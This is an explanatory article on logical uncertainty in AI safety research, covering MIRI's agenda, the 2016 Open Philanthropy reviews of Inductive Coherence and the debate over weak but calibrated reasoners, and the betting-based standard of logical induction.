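# Logical uncertainty as an AI safety problem: when limits on mathematical reasoning are dangerous

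## What it means to be uncertain about a calculation

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what known facts, rules or programs imply. For example, a chess player who knows the rules and can see the whole board may still be unable to say whether White has a forced win, because she has not had time to work out what the rules and the position imply. Philosophers and logicians have studied logical uncertainty since at least 1950. It matters to research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) because an AI system often has to act when the right choice depends on a calculation or proof it cannot finish. Some researchers think a powerful system that handles such cases badly could do serious harm, while others think it would mostly be less useful.

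The standard example is a digit of pi, such as the 10^100th decimal digit. The definition of pi fixes that digit, so chance plays no part, but Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, knows of nobody with the computing resources to find it in a reasonable time. Most people who think about whether the digit is a 7 settle on a probability of about 10%. That probability is useful for making decisions. For example, at 10%, a ticket that costs $1 and pays $20 if the digit is a 7 is a good buy.

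As Yuan points out, nobody has proved that the ten digits appear equally often in pi in the long run, and a proof would still only describe long-run frequencies, not this one digit. Yet any probability other than 1/10 for each digit seems worse. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) remark in *Logical Induction* that they would distrust the methods of a reasoner who was almost sure, for no reason, that the digit was a 9.

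Mathematicians routinely rely on such estimates. Yuan notes that, before any test, a reasonable probability that a large number N is prime is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N, or about 1 in 230 for a hundred-digit number. Suppose a mathematician then notices that her number is odd. This rules out the even half of the candidates, none of which are prime, so the chance doubles to about 1 in 115. She checks that 3 does not divide it, and the chance rises to about 1 in 77. She had the number from the start, so only her reasoning has changed the estimate. Most mathematicians never put numbers on such beliefs, as *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) observes, though anyone who calls a theorem surprising must have thought it unlikely before.

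### Logical and empirical uncertainty

Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish empirical from logical uncertainty using the example of a computer whose program is known but whose output is not. If the output depends on a coin toss that nobody in the room saw, the uncertainty is empirical. It concerns a fact not yet observed, and thinking can't reduce it, so someone has to look at the coin. If the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, and nobody in the room has done the calculation, the uncertainty is logical, and people can reduce it by thinking but not by looking around the room.

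Most real problems involve both empirical and logical uncertainty. Suppose a machine tosses a coin out of sight. On heads it prints "odd" or "even" according to the 87,653rd digit of pi, and on tails it prints "odd" regardless. Someone who knows neither the coin's result nor the digit should give "odd" a probability of 3/4, which is 1/2 for tails plus 1/4 for heads with an odd digit. If she sees that the coin landed heads, her probability drops to 1/2, and looking at the coin again won't change it. If she instead computes the digit and finds it odd, she is certain of the output without seeing the coin.

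A more practical example comes from *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, an April 2016 post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Garrabrant and colleagues worked. A program has to choose between two methods of sorting a list, quicksort and mergesort. Quicksort is usually faster on most lists, but it may not be on this one. The program has all the data it needs to find out by running and timing both, but that would take more time than the better choice would save, so it has to guess.

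A bounded reasoner has limited time and computing power, so it must often act before it has worked out the answer. Every person and every AI system is a bounded reasoner. Better sensors and more data reduce empirical uncertainty, but they can increase logical uncertainty, because each new observation has implications to work out.

### Why ordinary probability theory does not cover it

The statistician Leonard Savage noticed that the theory of personal probability absurdly requires anyone who bets on a remote digit of pi to compute the digit, even when the computation costs more than the prize. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking called the puzzle "entirely general", because the theory requires people to act on every logical implication of what they know.

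Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience. A logically omniscient reasoner already knows every consequence of what it believes. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces the problem to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book on the logic of knowledge. In the standard models of that logic, a person knows whatever is true in every situation she considers possible. Mathematical theorems are true in all of these situations, so she knows all of mathematics. Real reasoners fall far short of this. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, an agent could be certain of the exact mathematical description of its universe and still be uncertain about most of what that description implies.

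In probability theory the assumption enters through coherence. Coherent probabilities respect all the logical relations between statements, and Yuan sets out the requirement as three rules:

- A trivially true statement gets probability 1.
- Logically equivalent statements get the same probability.
- The probability of A equals the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A and not B".

Once a reasoner accepts the axioms of arithmetic, every provable statement is equivalent to the trivially true one, so by the second rule it gets probability 1. Every refutable statement gets 0. Only statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute can have probabilities in between. A long enough calculation settles the claim about pi, so its probability cannot be 10%. Garrabrant and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a different argument. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies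 that it is, because a provable statement follows from anything. No statement can be less probable than one that implies it, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

The axioms of probability alone do not force a probability of 0 or 1 on such statements. One can treat "the digit is a 0", "the digit is a 1" and so on as ten exclusive outcomes and give each 10% without breaking any axiom. This becomes impossible only under the further requirement of coherence, which is that the probabilities follow every logical equivalence, including those nobody has found. MIRI's post attributed the problem to the axioms, but a reviewer commissioned by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy doubted this and pointed to coherence instead (*Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda*, 2016). *Logical Induction* (2016) states without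 qualification that probability-theoretic reasoners cannot be uncertain about logical facts. A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), adds the condition that their beliefs respect basic logical constraints.

The correction matters because a designer can weaken coherence without giving up probability. Hacking and, much later, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed ways to do this, in which the reasoner has to respect a logical relation only after somebody has proved it. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves the probabilities unconstrained before the proof. A rule that allows a probability of either 10% or 95% for a 7 gives a bounded reasoner very little guidance.

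Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a belief in the light of evidence, runs into the same difficulty:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Revising the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E requires P(E given H), the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. *Embedded Agency* stresses that each hypothesis must therefore come with definite predictions, which somebody has to deduce. Suppose a screen shows a 7, printed by one of two programs that were equally likely beforehand. Program A prints the last digit of a calculation that takes a month, and program B prints a random digit. If A's calculation ends in 7, Bayes' rule gives A a probability of about 91%. If it ends in any other digit, A is impossible. A reasoner who has not run the calculation can only assign a 10% probability to A printing a 7, which leaves A at 50%, so seeing the 7 does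 not help her tell which program printed it.

### Calibration

A bounded reasoner can't be expected to be fully coherent. A more modest requirement is calibration, which means that the reasoner's stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 90% of the claims it holds at 90% confidence should be true. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a reasoner is not very reliable if 80% of the claims it holds at 30% turn out to be true.

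The table compares two reasoners on claims about distant digits of pi that neither has computed. The figures are made up, based on the assumption that the ten digits keep appearing about equally often.

| A hundred claims of the form | True | First reasoner's confidence | Second reasoner's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This digit is a 7" | 10 | 10% | 1% |
| "This digit is even" | 50 | 50% | 50% |
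| "This digit is not a 7" | 90 | 90% | 99% |

The first reasoner is calibrated, but the second is overconfident at both ends of the probability scale. When it claims 99% confidence, it is wrong ten times in a hundred instead of once. Anyone who relied on that 99% to decide whether to double-check would meet ten times as many errors as they planned for.

The first reasoner cannot compute any of these digits, yet it is perfectly calibrated about them. A machine that could compute them all would assign every claim 0% or 100%, and would be just as well calibrated but far more useful. A reasoner can even be calibrated without examining the claims. If a list contains every claim together with its denial, the reasoner can assign 50% to everything, and half the claims will be true. Calibration therefore measures whether a reasoner's confidence can be trusted on the whole, not how much it can work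 out. It is also an average over a set of claims, so a reasoner can be well calibrated on arithmetic and badly calibrated on, say, predictions about software.

### How the subject entered AI safety

MIRI brought logical uncertainty into AI safety. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out its research agenda for systems more intelligent than people. Much of the agenda described a programme called highly reliable agent design, which aimed to find the principles of good reasoning and decision-making before building advanced AI on them. Logical uncertainty was one of the programme's four topics. In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein followed with *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*, the third of six reports explaining the agenda. Its abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New report*, describes a reasoner that knows a programming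 language and a program but not what the program outputs. According to the abstract, most practical reasoning is like this to some degree, no satisfactory theory of it exists, and builders of highly reliable artificial reasoners will need a better one.

Soares and Fallenstein argue in the agenda that an agent is reasoning under logical uncertainty when it works out the consequences of a plan, the effects of running a piece of software or the meaning of an observation, so nearly all of a very capable system's thinking will be of this kind. They conclude that it is "vitally important" for such reasoning to be reliable and trustworthy. They add that nobody can yet say precisely what "reliable" means here, because the existing tools, from game theory to standard probability theory, assume logical omniscience.

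They think testing a system is not enough, because a capable search process finds solutions its designers never imagined. In one experiment they cite, an evolutionary algorithm set to build an oscillator turned the tracks of a circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Because they expect the stakes to be high, they want an explanation of why a system should work outside the test as well as evidence that it passed. Their model is chess, where Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of moves. No machine can search the whole tree, but his description defines what practical methods should approximate.

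It is hard to dispute that almost all reasoning involves logical uncertainty, but this does little to show that logical uncertainty is dangerous. Engineers reason under it every day without a theory of it, and their bridges stand. The agenda's section on the topic describes no case in which poor reasoning about a calculation leads to a disaster. Soares and Fallenstein were worried about a system that, unlike the engineers, acts beyond human oversight and perhaps redesigns itself. Their argument is only as strong as the link between that situation and errors in reasoning about calculations.

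Work on the topic has continued past the agenda's first years. In *Math for AI safety*, a survey of open problems, Levine (2026) considers AI agents that can read each other's source code before they interact. One design cooperates only if it can prove, within a fixed budget, that the other program will cooperate too. Levine writes that an agent that meets an unfamiliar program may need a degree of confidence in what the program will do before any proof is available.

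MIRI's case for studying logical uncertainty mixes two questions. The first is whether a system's own bad reasoning is dangerous. Levine gives the example of a delivery drone with a harmless goal and a faulty map, which sets a pizza down on a motorway. In the logical version, the drone has a perfect map but miscalculates whether its battery will last the route. Whether such an error causes harm depends on what the drone does when it is unsure and what it is flying over.

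The other question is whether the people who build the machine need a theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty to make it safe. The two questions can have different answers. The drone's miscalculation could be deadly, yet its makers might prevent it without such a theory, by using a larger battery and running a thousand test flights. Or the drone might reason well enough for its job while its makers lack the sound method they need to estimate what its software will do in conditions they cannot run in advance.

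## The objection that a weak reasoner can be a safe one

A system that cannot finish a calculation may be harmless if it has suitably low confidence in the answer. An anonymous reviewer made this objection in a 2016 review of a MIRI paper. The reviewer added that a system could meet MIRI's mathematical standard for good reasoning and still be dangerous.

### The 2016 reviews

Open Philanthropy commissioned the assessment while deciding whether to fund MIRI. It had found MIRI's research hard to judge because much of the work fits no established academic field. MIRI submitted five recent results that it thought particularly noteworthy, four of them about logical uncertainty. The twelve reviewers were four technical advisers to the foundation, seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The foundation later published the reviews of the three papers that MIRI had finished, without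 naming the reviewers.

One of the three was *Inductive Coherence*. Two advisers reviewed it, but one of the foundation's four advisers did not agree to publication, and Open Philanthropy's file contains only one internal review of the paper and two external ones. The objection comes from the internal review.

The reviewer rated the paper somewhere between "No special claim to relevance" and "Less promising than usual" compared with other approaches to safe AI. The reviewer thought it was better written than most papers, but neither the paper nor MIRI's announcement explained how the result would make an AI system safer, so the reviewer had to guess. The reviewer also thought it "very possible" that they had misunderstood the result.

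The rating alone is weak evidence. Before the reviews arrived, Soares, who was MIRI's executive director and a co-author of the paper, gave a 45% chance that an adviser would call it bad as progress on AI risk, a 35% chance of "meh" and a 20% chance of good. He published these predictions in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). Open Philanthropy summed up most of the work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", but acknowledged that MIRI had expected a cool reception whether or not it was making progress. The reviewer's arguments are more useful than the rating because anyone can check them.

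### What inductive coherence requires

MIRI first called the property uniform coherence, the name the reviews use. It is a substitute for full coherence, which no program can achieve. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) shows that requiring only that probabilities eventually become coherent would achieve little. A program could meet that requirement by assigning arbitrary probabilities to a claim about a long calculation and switching to 0 or 1 only after finishing the calculation. It would never give a sensible estimate of anything it had not already worked out.

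Their stronger requirement applies to a reasoner that works in stages and can revise its probabilities at each one. Write $M_n(\phi)$ for the probability it gives to the statement $\phi$ at stage n. The requirement concerns lists of statements that a program can write out quickly, meaning that the time it takes to reach the nth statement grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A reasoner is inductively coherent if three things hold as n grows without limit:

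- The probability of a plain contradiction tends to 0.
- If each statement in such a list provably implies the next, the probability of the nth statement at stage n settles down to a fixed value.
- If there are three such lists, and for every n exactly one of the three nth statements is provably true, their probabilities at stage n tend to a total of 1.

The last condition needs care, because a proof has to show only that exactly one of the three is true, without showing which. In symbols:

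$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\left[M_n(\phi_n)+M_n(\psi_n)+M_n(\chi_n)\right]=1$$

For example, let the nth statements be "program n outputs an odd number", "program n outputs an even number" and "program n outputs neither". A computer can write these down immediately, even if program n would take a million years to run. An inductively coherent reasoner must eventually give the three statements probabilities that add up to nearly 1, even for programs that would take it too long to run.

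The same condition applies to theorems. Suppose the first list contains only provable statements, and the other two contain only contradictions. The probabilities of the contradictions tend to 0, so those of the provable statements must tend to 1, however long their proofs are. But the paper acknowledges that the definition does not require a reasoner to assign a probability of 10% to the claim that a distant digit of pi is a 7.

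Garrabrant and colleagues also describe an algorithm that has the property. It generates random programs and treats their output as mathematical claims. It accepts each program's claims unless it finds that they contradict claims it has already accepted. The probability of a statement is the chance that it ends up among the accepted claims. At stage n, the algorithm searches for contradictions using proofs up to $2^n$ symbols long.

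There are $2^{2^n}$ strings of zeros and ones of length $2^n$, so this kind of search soon becomes hopeless. One of the external reviewers said the running time was doubly exponential in n and guessed that any other method would be about as slow. If stage n took exactly $2^{2^n}$ steps, stage 5 would take about 4 billion, and the number of steps in stage 10 would have 309 digits.

### Weak but calibrated

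The internal reviewer thought that inductive coherence measures how strong a reasoner is and has little to do with safety. In the reviewer's view, a system that misses some kind of pattern "could be perfectly safe as long as it is well calibrated", because it would be suitably unsure about whatever it could not prove.

Suppose the controller of a water network has an hour to decide whether to adopt a new valve schedule. It has all the facts about the pipes, but simulating the schedule would take a week. A strong reasoner might find a shortcut and prove the schedule safe. A weaker one finds no shortcut and gives a 20% probability that a pipe will burst, because that is how often such schedules fail. It keeps the old schedule and refers the question to an engineer. The weaker controller is less useful, since the network wastes some electricity for a week, but it is just as safe, since no pipe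 bursts.

This works because the controller abstains (declines to act when its confidence is too low) and because keeping the old schedule is harmless. Calibration guarantees neither condition. A controller that gave the same accurate 20% estimate, but was instructed to go ahead at any risk below 30%, would burst a pipe with one in five such schedules. The reviewer was right to write only that a calibrated system "could be" safe.

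Missing a pattern can also ruin calibration when the questions change. Suppose a program crashes exactly when its input is a multiple of seven. A reasoner that has seen one run in seven crash but hasn't spotted the pattern gives every new input a 14% chance of crashing. This is well calibrated over a broad mix of inputs. Then an office starts running the program only on days 7, 14, 21 and so on after installation, with the day number as the input. Every run now crashes, but the reasoner still gives each one a 14% chance of crashing. The reviewer's weak but safe system therefore has to be calibrated on the questions it will face, which is harder the more patterns it misses.

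### Certain until day 1,000

The reviewer also argued that a system whose reasoning will eventually be perfect can be dangerous now. Inductive coherence is an asymptotic guarantee, meaning that it covers what a method does eventually but not at any given moment. A system can satisfy it and still be certain of a claim it has not proved, as long as more computing would correct any error.

A toy reasoner shows that this is literally true. Take any inductively coherent reasoner M and suppose that it completes one stage a day. Build a second reasoner, T, that is certain of every claim it has not disproved until day 1,000, when it switches to M's probabilities:

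$$T_n(\phi)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } n<1000 \text{ and T has found a disproof of } \phi\\ 1 & \text{if } n<1000 \text{ and T has found no disproof of } \phi\\ M_n(\phi) & \text{if } n\ge 1000\end{cases}$$

On day 500, T is certain that the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7. It is also certain that the digit is a 3, and that it is each of the other eight digits. Suppose someone offers T ten tickets, one for each digit, and each ticket pays $20 if its digit is correct. T will value every ticket at $20, so if they are priced at $19 each, it will buy all ten, spending $190 to collect $20.

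T is nevertheless inductively coherent. From day 1,000 onwards, it assigns every statement the same probability as M. All three conditions for inductive coherence are about limits, which do not depend on the first 999 terms of a sequence. T's probability for a contradiction therefore tends to 0 because M's does. For any list of statements $\phi_n$, the probabilities $T_n(\phi_n)$ settle down whenever M's do, and T's totals tend to 1 whenever M's do. T is also a valid program, since it only needs an extra instruction that checks the date. The proof would also work with a million days in place of 1,000.

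The assumption of one stage a day is also generous, because at the running time given above, no computer could finish stage 10 of MIRI's algorithm. If M were that algorithm, a real machine running T would never complete the stage at which T corrects itself.

The external reviewer who worked out the running time also pointed out that someone who has to decide soon must use the probabilities from an early stage, and cannot tell from the definition how close they are to the final ones. The reviewer strongly suspected that no algorithm can determine this in general.

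MIRI's next theory, logical induction, sets a much stronger requirement but has the same gap. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a reasoner that meets the requirement still meets it after any change to its probabilities on a finite number of days. They point out that one could completely ruin its beliefs on the 23rd day. The reasoner might briefly be certain, for instance, that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four. Garrabrant and colleagues distrust such groundless certainty, but they state that their requirement does not rule it out at any particular time.

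The guarantee alone is not enough reason to trust a system, because T has it too. Nobody would build T on purpose, and MIRI's algorithms may behave very differently from T in practice.

### Weak and pathological reasoning

T's early reasoning is pathological, meaning it goes wrong systematically, in this case by being certain without grounds. The problem isn't weakness, since T is exactly as strong as M from day 1,000 onward. If the water network's controller reasoned like T, it would be certain that the new schedule was safe and equally certain that it was unsafe. How it set the valves would depend on which statement its software happened to look up.

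The reviewer expected any safety problems caused by reasoning to be subtle. T's flaw is easy to catch, because anyone who asks it about a claim and its denial will get 100% for both. A reasoner whose probabilities always add up correctly, but are ten percentage points too high for claims that its own plan will work, would pass that test. The reviewer's example was Q-learning, a common trial-and-error training method that tends to overestimate how good a situation is.

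The reviewer was not quite consistent about what separates a weak reasoner from a pathological one. They treated a system that gives bad probabilities until it has solved a problem as merely weak, but warned that one that is certain without proof might be dangerous, even though baseless certainty is also a bad probability. The two remarks are compatible if the danger depends on the direction of the error. Someone who gets 50% from a system when the right figure is 95% will probably check the answer, but someone who gets 100% when the right figure is 50% has no reason to.

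The reviewer also conceded that most of the powerful AI systems they could think of would include some component that reasons, and that it "could be extremely dangerous" if that reasoning were pathological. They thought this was a possible but unlikely way for a system to become unsafe. They gave no probability or argument to support this. The probability matters because a small chance of an extreme harm can still justify a good deal of research, depending on how small the chance is and what else the researchers could be doing.

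The reviewer mainly recommended studying whether a particular system behaves reasonably with the computing time it has, and thought that asymptotic results would then follow easily. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, estimates its chance of winning from each position. If it has a winning strategy from one position, it should also estimate a high chance of winning from any position in which it can move to that one, much as a reasoner should be at least as sure of a statement as of anything that implies it. The reviewer gave no proof but was fairly certain that AlphaGo's estimates would respect such relations increasingly well as its search and neural network grew, and that researchers could prove much more about this than inductive coherence guarantees.

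They also said MIRI's approach might matter if AI developed in a radically different direction from the deep learning systems of the time, if it developed so fast that any preparation was valuable, or if computing power became nearly unlimited. Open Philanthropy's advisers had a similar view of MIRI's agenda as a whole, and strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

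### What Soares conceded

The internal reviewer said that MIRI's announcement should have blamed coherence, not the axioms of probability. Soares called this "a good point" and explained that he had been thinking of probabilities for statements with the usual logical connections between them. A designer can ignore these connections and treat a claim and its denial as two unrelated labels, but the resulting probabilities don't help in reasoning about either.

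Soares wrote that he was "completely on board" with the idea that the perfect is the enemy of the good. He described the research as an attempt to use simple mathematical models to fill basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning. This fairly describes MIRI's motives, but it does not answer the objection. Soares did not dispute that a weak, calibrated system can be safe, or that an inductively coherent one can be dangerous when its computing time is limited.

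He also agreed that research like the work on Q-learning is a good place to focus effort, but he expected other machine learning researchers to do it anyway, so he thought MIRI could contribute more elsewhere. He guessed that his real disagreement with the reviewer was about whether people can make very capable systems safe without a principled understanding of how those systems reason.

Soares also conceded to the second external reviewer that the lack of natural examples in which the algorithm does better than earlier ones was a weakness. When the same reviewer complained that searching through all proofs takes exponential time, Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. To him "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable", which was progress because earlier accounts of ideal reasoning cannot be computed at all. That is a reasonable defence of a theory, but it gives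 no reason to trust a system that has to act in limited time.

He also agreed that the paper was not especially compelling on its own. It interested him because its method clashed with the one in a companion paper, which could learn to assign a probability of about 10% to each possible digit of pi. The internal reviewer had said that reconciling the two might be more exciting, and MIRI did so within months with logical induction. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), a very positive review of that work by an outstanding machine learning researcher was a large part of why the foundation increased its support from $500,000 to $3.75 million over three years. Its advisers' opinions as a whole still left the foundation sceptical of the research's value.

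Soares did not respond directly to the reviewer's view that flawed reasoning is unlikely to cause harm. He clearly disagreed, since elsewhere in his comments he called robust and reliable abstract reasoning a crucial part of making AI safe.

He also argued, in reply to a review of the companion paper, that a sufficiently advanced AI system will have reasons to correct irrationalities in its own thinking, because better reasoning helps with almost any goal. If people rely on some irrationality to keep the system safe, they will have to work out how to stop the system from removing it. This is a good argument against a design that is safe only because the system can't work something out. It is weaker against the reviewer's version of the objection, in which safety comes from calibration, because a reasoner can become stronger and stay calibrated.

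### What the objection leaves to be shown

The objection succeeds against any argument that infers a system is dangerous just because it cannot do a calculation. Anyone making that argument must also show that the system will be confidently wrong where it should be unsure, and that it or someone else will act on the error before anybody catches it. T meets the first condition by construction, but it is harmless if it only prints probabilities and nobody uses them.

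Anyone who relies on the objection to call a weak system safe also needs evidence that the system is calibrated on the questions it will face in use, and that it has a harmless option and takes it when unsure. Neither the reviewer nor Soares offered measurements of how often real systems are certain of things they have not worked out, so their exchange could not settle how likely the dangerous case is.

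## Which standard to hold a bounded reasoner to

To call a reasoner's confidence wrong, we need a standard for what it should have been. Calibration is one measurable standard. The main theoretical proposal is logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. A reasoner fails this standard if an opponent with limited computing power could keep making money forever by betting against its probabilities.

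A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person accepts one at a time but that together are certain to lose her money. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that probabilities should be coherent because a coherent reasoner never accepts a Dutch book. A bounded reasoner cannot meet that standard because, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* points out, a bookmaker can run a Dutch book against her as soon as he knows one logical fact that she doesn't. For example, if he has computed a distant digit of pi and found a 3, he can sell her a ticket for ten cents that pays a dollar if the digit is 7, and she is certain to lose.

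Garrabrant and colleagues therefore set a weaker standard. Their reasoner may lose some bets, but no efficient opponent should be able to win an unlimited amount from it while risking only a limited amount.

### How the betting works

Each statement has a share, which is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the reasoner gives every statement a probability, and it has to buy or sell the statement's share at that price. If it gives a statement 75%, anyone can buy or sell the share for 75 cents.

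A slow process reveals theorems. By day n, it might have listed every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner sees this list and tries to assign probabilities to the statements not yet on it.

The opponents are traders, which are programs that use the prices so far to compute what to buy and sell each day. They must be efficiently computable, meaning that the time a trader takes to produce its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also change smoothly with prices. Otherwise, a statement such as "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents" would have no workable price, because traders could switch abruptly from buying it below 50 cents to selling it at 50.

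Many of a trader's shares will be in statements that nobody has settled yet. To value them, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labelling statements true or false that agrees with the theorems revealed so far and with the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". Each labelling gives the trader's holdings a possible value. Write $T_i$ for its trades on day i, $D_n$ for the theorems revealed by day n, and $W$ for a labelling. The trader exploits the reasoner if the set

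$$\left\{\,W\!\left(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\right) : n\ge 1,\ W \text{ agrees with } D_n\right\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

A trader can profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose it buys ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten of B at 30 cents each, spending $5 in all, and "A or B" is later proved. Its shares are then worth at least $10 in every true/false labelling consistent with that theorem, even if nobody ever proves either statement on its own.

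### A trader who sells sevens

Suppose that every day the reasoner must assign a probability to the claim that a certain digit of pi is a 7. The digits have to be too distant for the traders to compute. Known methods find the nth digit in a time that grows like a fixed power of n, so an efficient trader could compute the nth digit on day n. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could write out even the fourth position.

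Suppose a tenth of these digits are sevens and the reasoner prices every claim that a digit is a seven at $0.50. A trader who sells one share on each of 1,000 digits collects $500 and later pays $1 for each of the about 100 sevens. The trader keeps about $400, or $0.40 a share.

The trader can't sell all 1,000 shares at once. Until the digits are known, they could all be sevens, and then the trader would owe $1,000 but have only $500. If it kept selling this way, its possible losses would have no limit. The trader in the published proof avoids this by selling one share at a time and waiting until the process settles that digit before selling the next. It can still lose money on a run of sevens, but if sevens make up a tenth of the digits in the long run, its winnings can grow without limit while its losses stay limited.

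The same trader, or one that buys where this one sells, can profit from smaller errors:

| Price of "this digit is a 7" | Profitable trade | Average profit per share | Profit over 1,000 trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | Sell | $0.40 | $400 |
| $0.11 | Sell | $0.01 | $10 |
| $0.10 | None | $0 | $0 |
| $0.05 | Buy | $0.05 | $50 |

If the pricing error never ends, a profit of even a cent per share adds up without limit, so a logical inductor's price has to approach $0.10. MIRI's earlier criterion, inductive coherence, did not require this.

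Now suppose the reasoner charges $0.50 for the first 1,000 digits and $0.10 from then on. The trader wins about $400 and then stops winning. Because its profit has an upper limit, the trader has not exploited the reasoner by the standard of logical induction, and the 1,000 bad prices don't count as a fault.

### What a logical inductor eventually gets right

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any theorem-revealing process of this kind, and that every logical inductor has many good properties, several of which matter for safety. All of these concern lists of statements that a program can write out efficiently, where the reasoner assigns a probability to the nth statement on day n.

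**Patterns ahead of proof.** The price of the nth statement on day n tends to 1 if every statement on such a list is provable, and to 0 if every statement is disprovable. For example, suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes an enormous time to run, and there is no general proof that its output is always one of these. The result for any single input can still be proved by running the program and recording the output. A logical inductor comes to assign high probability, by day n, to the output on input n being 0, 1 or 2, long before the run would finish. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checks enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the rest. The theorem puts no limit on how long a logical inductor takes to reach this point.

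The result about sevens requires that every statement on the list be provable or disprovable, and that the truths look random to the traders. The truths look random if no rule a trader could use to pick infinitely many statements from the list, including rules based on the prices, would give a long-run proportion of truths other than p. The price then tends to p. Nobody has proved that the digits of pi look random in this sense, so the 10% figure assumes that they do.

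**Calibration.** Suppose every statement in a list is provable or disprovable, and the price falls between, say, 0.79 and 0.81 on infinitely many days. (Strictly, the theorem gives less weight to prices near the ends of the range, and the weights must add up to infinity.) If the proportion of truths among the statements priced in that range converges, its limit is within the range. If it doesn't converge, it still returns to the range, or arbitrarily close to it, infinitely often, but it may be far away in between.

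Garrabrant and colleagues call calibration alone a weak property because a reasoner can cheat. If too few of its 80% claims are coming true, it can assign 80% to some claims it is sure of, which raises the fraction that come true. They therefore also prove a result about bias, the average difference between a claim's price and its truth value. For any infinite selection that a trader could make from the list, if the bias converges, it converges to zero.

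They can guarantee that the bias will settle if the reasoner gets feedback in time. A program must be able to work out whether each selected statement is true before the reasoner has to assign a probability to the next one. More exactly, the time this takes must grow at most in proportion to the number of the day on which the next statement comes up. A system that always has to commit to a new plan before learning how the last one turned out does not meet this condition.

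**Beliefs about itself.** A system that abstains when its confidence is below 95% needs to know what its confidence is. Suppose someone asks a logical inductor on day n whether its price for the nth statement is between $a_n$ and $b_n$, where a trader could work out both limits from the prices. For any efficiently computable margins $\delta_n$ that shrink to zero, there are errors $\varepsilon_n$ that also shrink to zero, such that:

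- if the price is inside the range by more than $\delta_n$, the reasoner gives "yes" a probability above $1-\varepsilon_n$;
- if the price is outside the range by more than $\delta_n$, it gives "yes" a probability below $\varepsilon_n$.

The theorem gives no guarantee within the margin, which is how it avoids paradox. An example is the earlier statement, "The price of this statement today is below 50 cents." A logical inductor's price for such statements tends to 50 cents, and gets so close that no efficient trader can predict which side of 50 cents it will fall on.

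**Self-trust.** Suppose a logical inductor considers the possibility that it will later give a statement more than 95%. Roughly speaking, it should then give the statement at least 95% now:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\big(\phi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\phi)>p\big)\gtrsim p$$

The exact theorem requires that a program can compute the later date in time at most a fixed power of that date, and that a trader could work out the threshold p from the prices. It also replaces the sharp condition "more than p" with one that takes effect gradually over a small margin, because the same paradoxical statements would make the theorem false with a sharp condition. Like the others, it holds only in the limit. It describes only what the reasoner expects of its later prices. The results on calibration and bias address whether those prices deserve the trust.

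### What the standard permits on a given day

Logical induction can't help someone who has to decide today whether to let a system act. As the example of the 23rd day showed, you can change a logical inductor's prices in any way on finitely many days and it will still be a logical inductor. Roughly, this is because the standard forbids only infinite winnings, and the changes can add only a finite amount to a trader's winnings, since the trader places finitely many orders on the altered days and no share is worth more than a dollar.

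Therefore, nothing a reasoner believes before a given date can violate the standard. A tester also cannot find out whether a system meets the standard by watching it. A million days of prices, whether absurd or excellent, do not show whether it does, because that depends entirely on its prices after those days.

The standard also doesn't account for how much an error matters outside the market. A share in "this digit is a 7" and a share in "this dam will hold" both pay a dollar. If a reasoner is wrongly certain about either claim once, a trader wins a finite amount, even though the error about the dam could do more harm.

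A logical inductor can't stay certain of something forever without grounds. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a statement is neither provable nor disprovable, the probability the inductor assigns to it converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. They also describe an actual algorithm, which should be judged by its behavior.

### What the algorithm does each day

The algorithm works from a list of all efficiently computable traders. On day n it takes the first n of them, limits how much each can lose, and combines them into one large trader in which those further down the list count for less. It then looks for prices at which the large trader can gain no more than $2^{-n}$ dollars from that day's trades, whichever statements are true. Because traders respond smoothly to prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at some set of prices the large trader will buy only at $1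 and sell only at $0, so it can't profit. The algorithm finds a close enough approximation to these prices by trying one list of prices after another.

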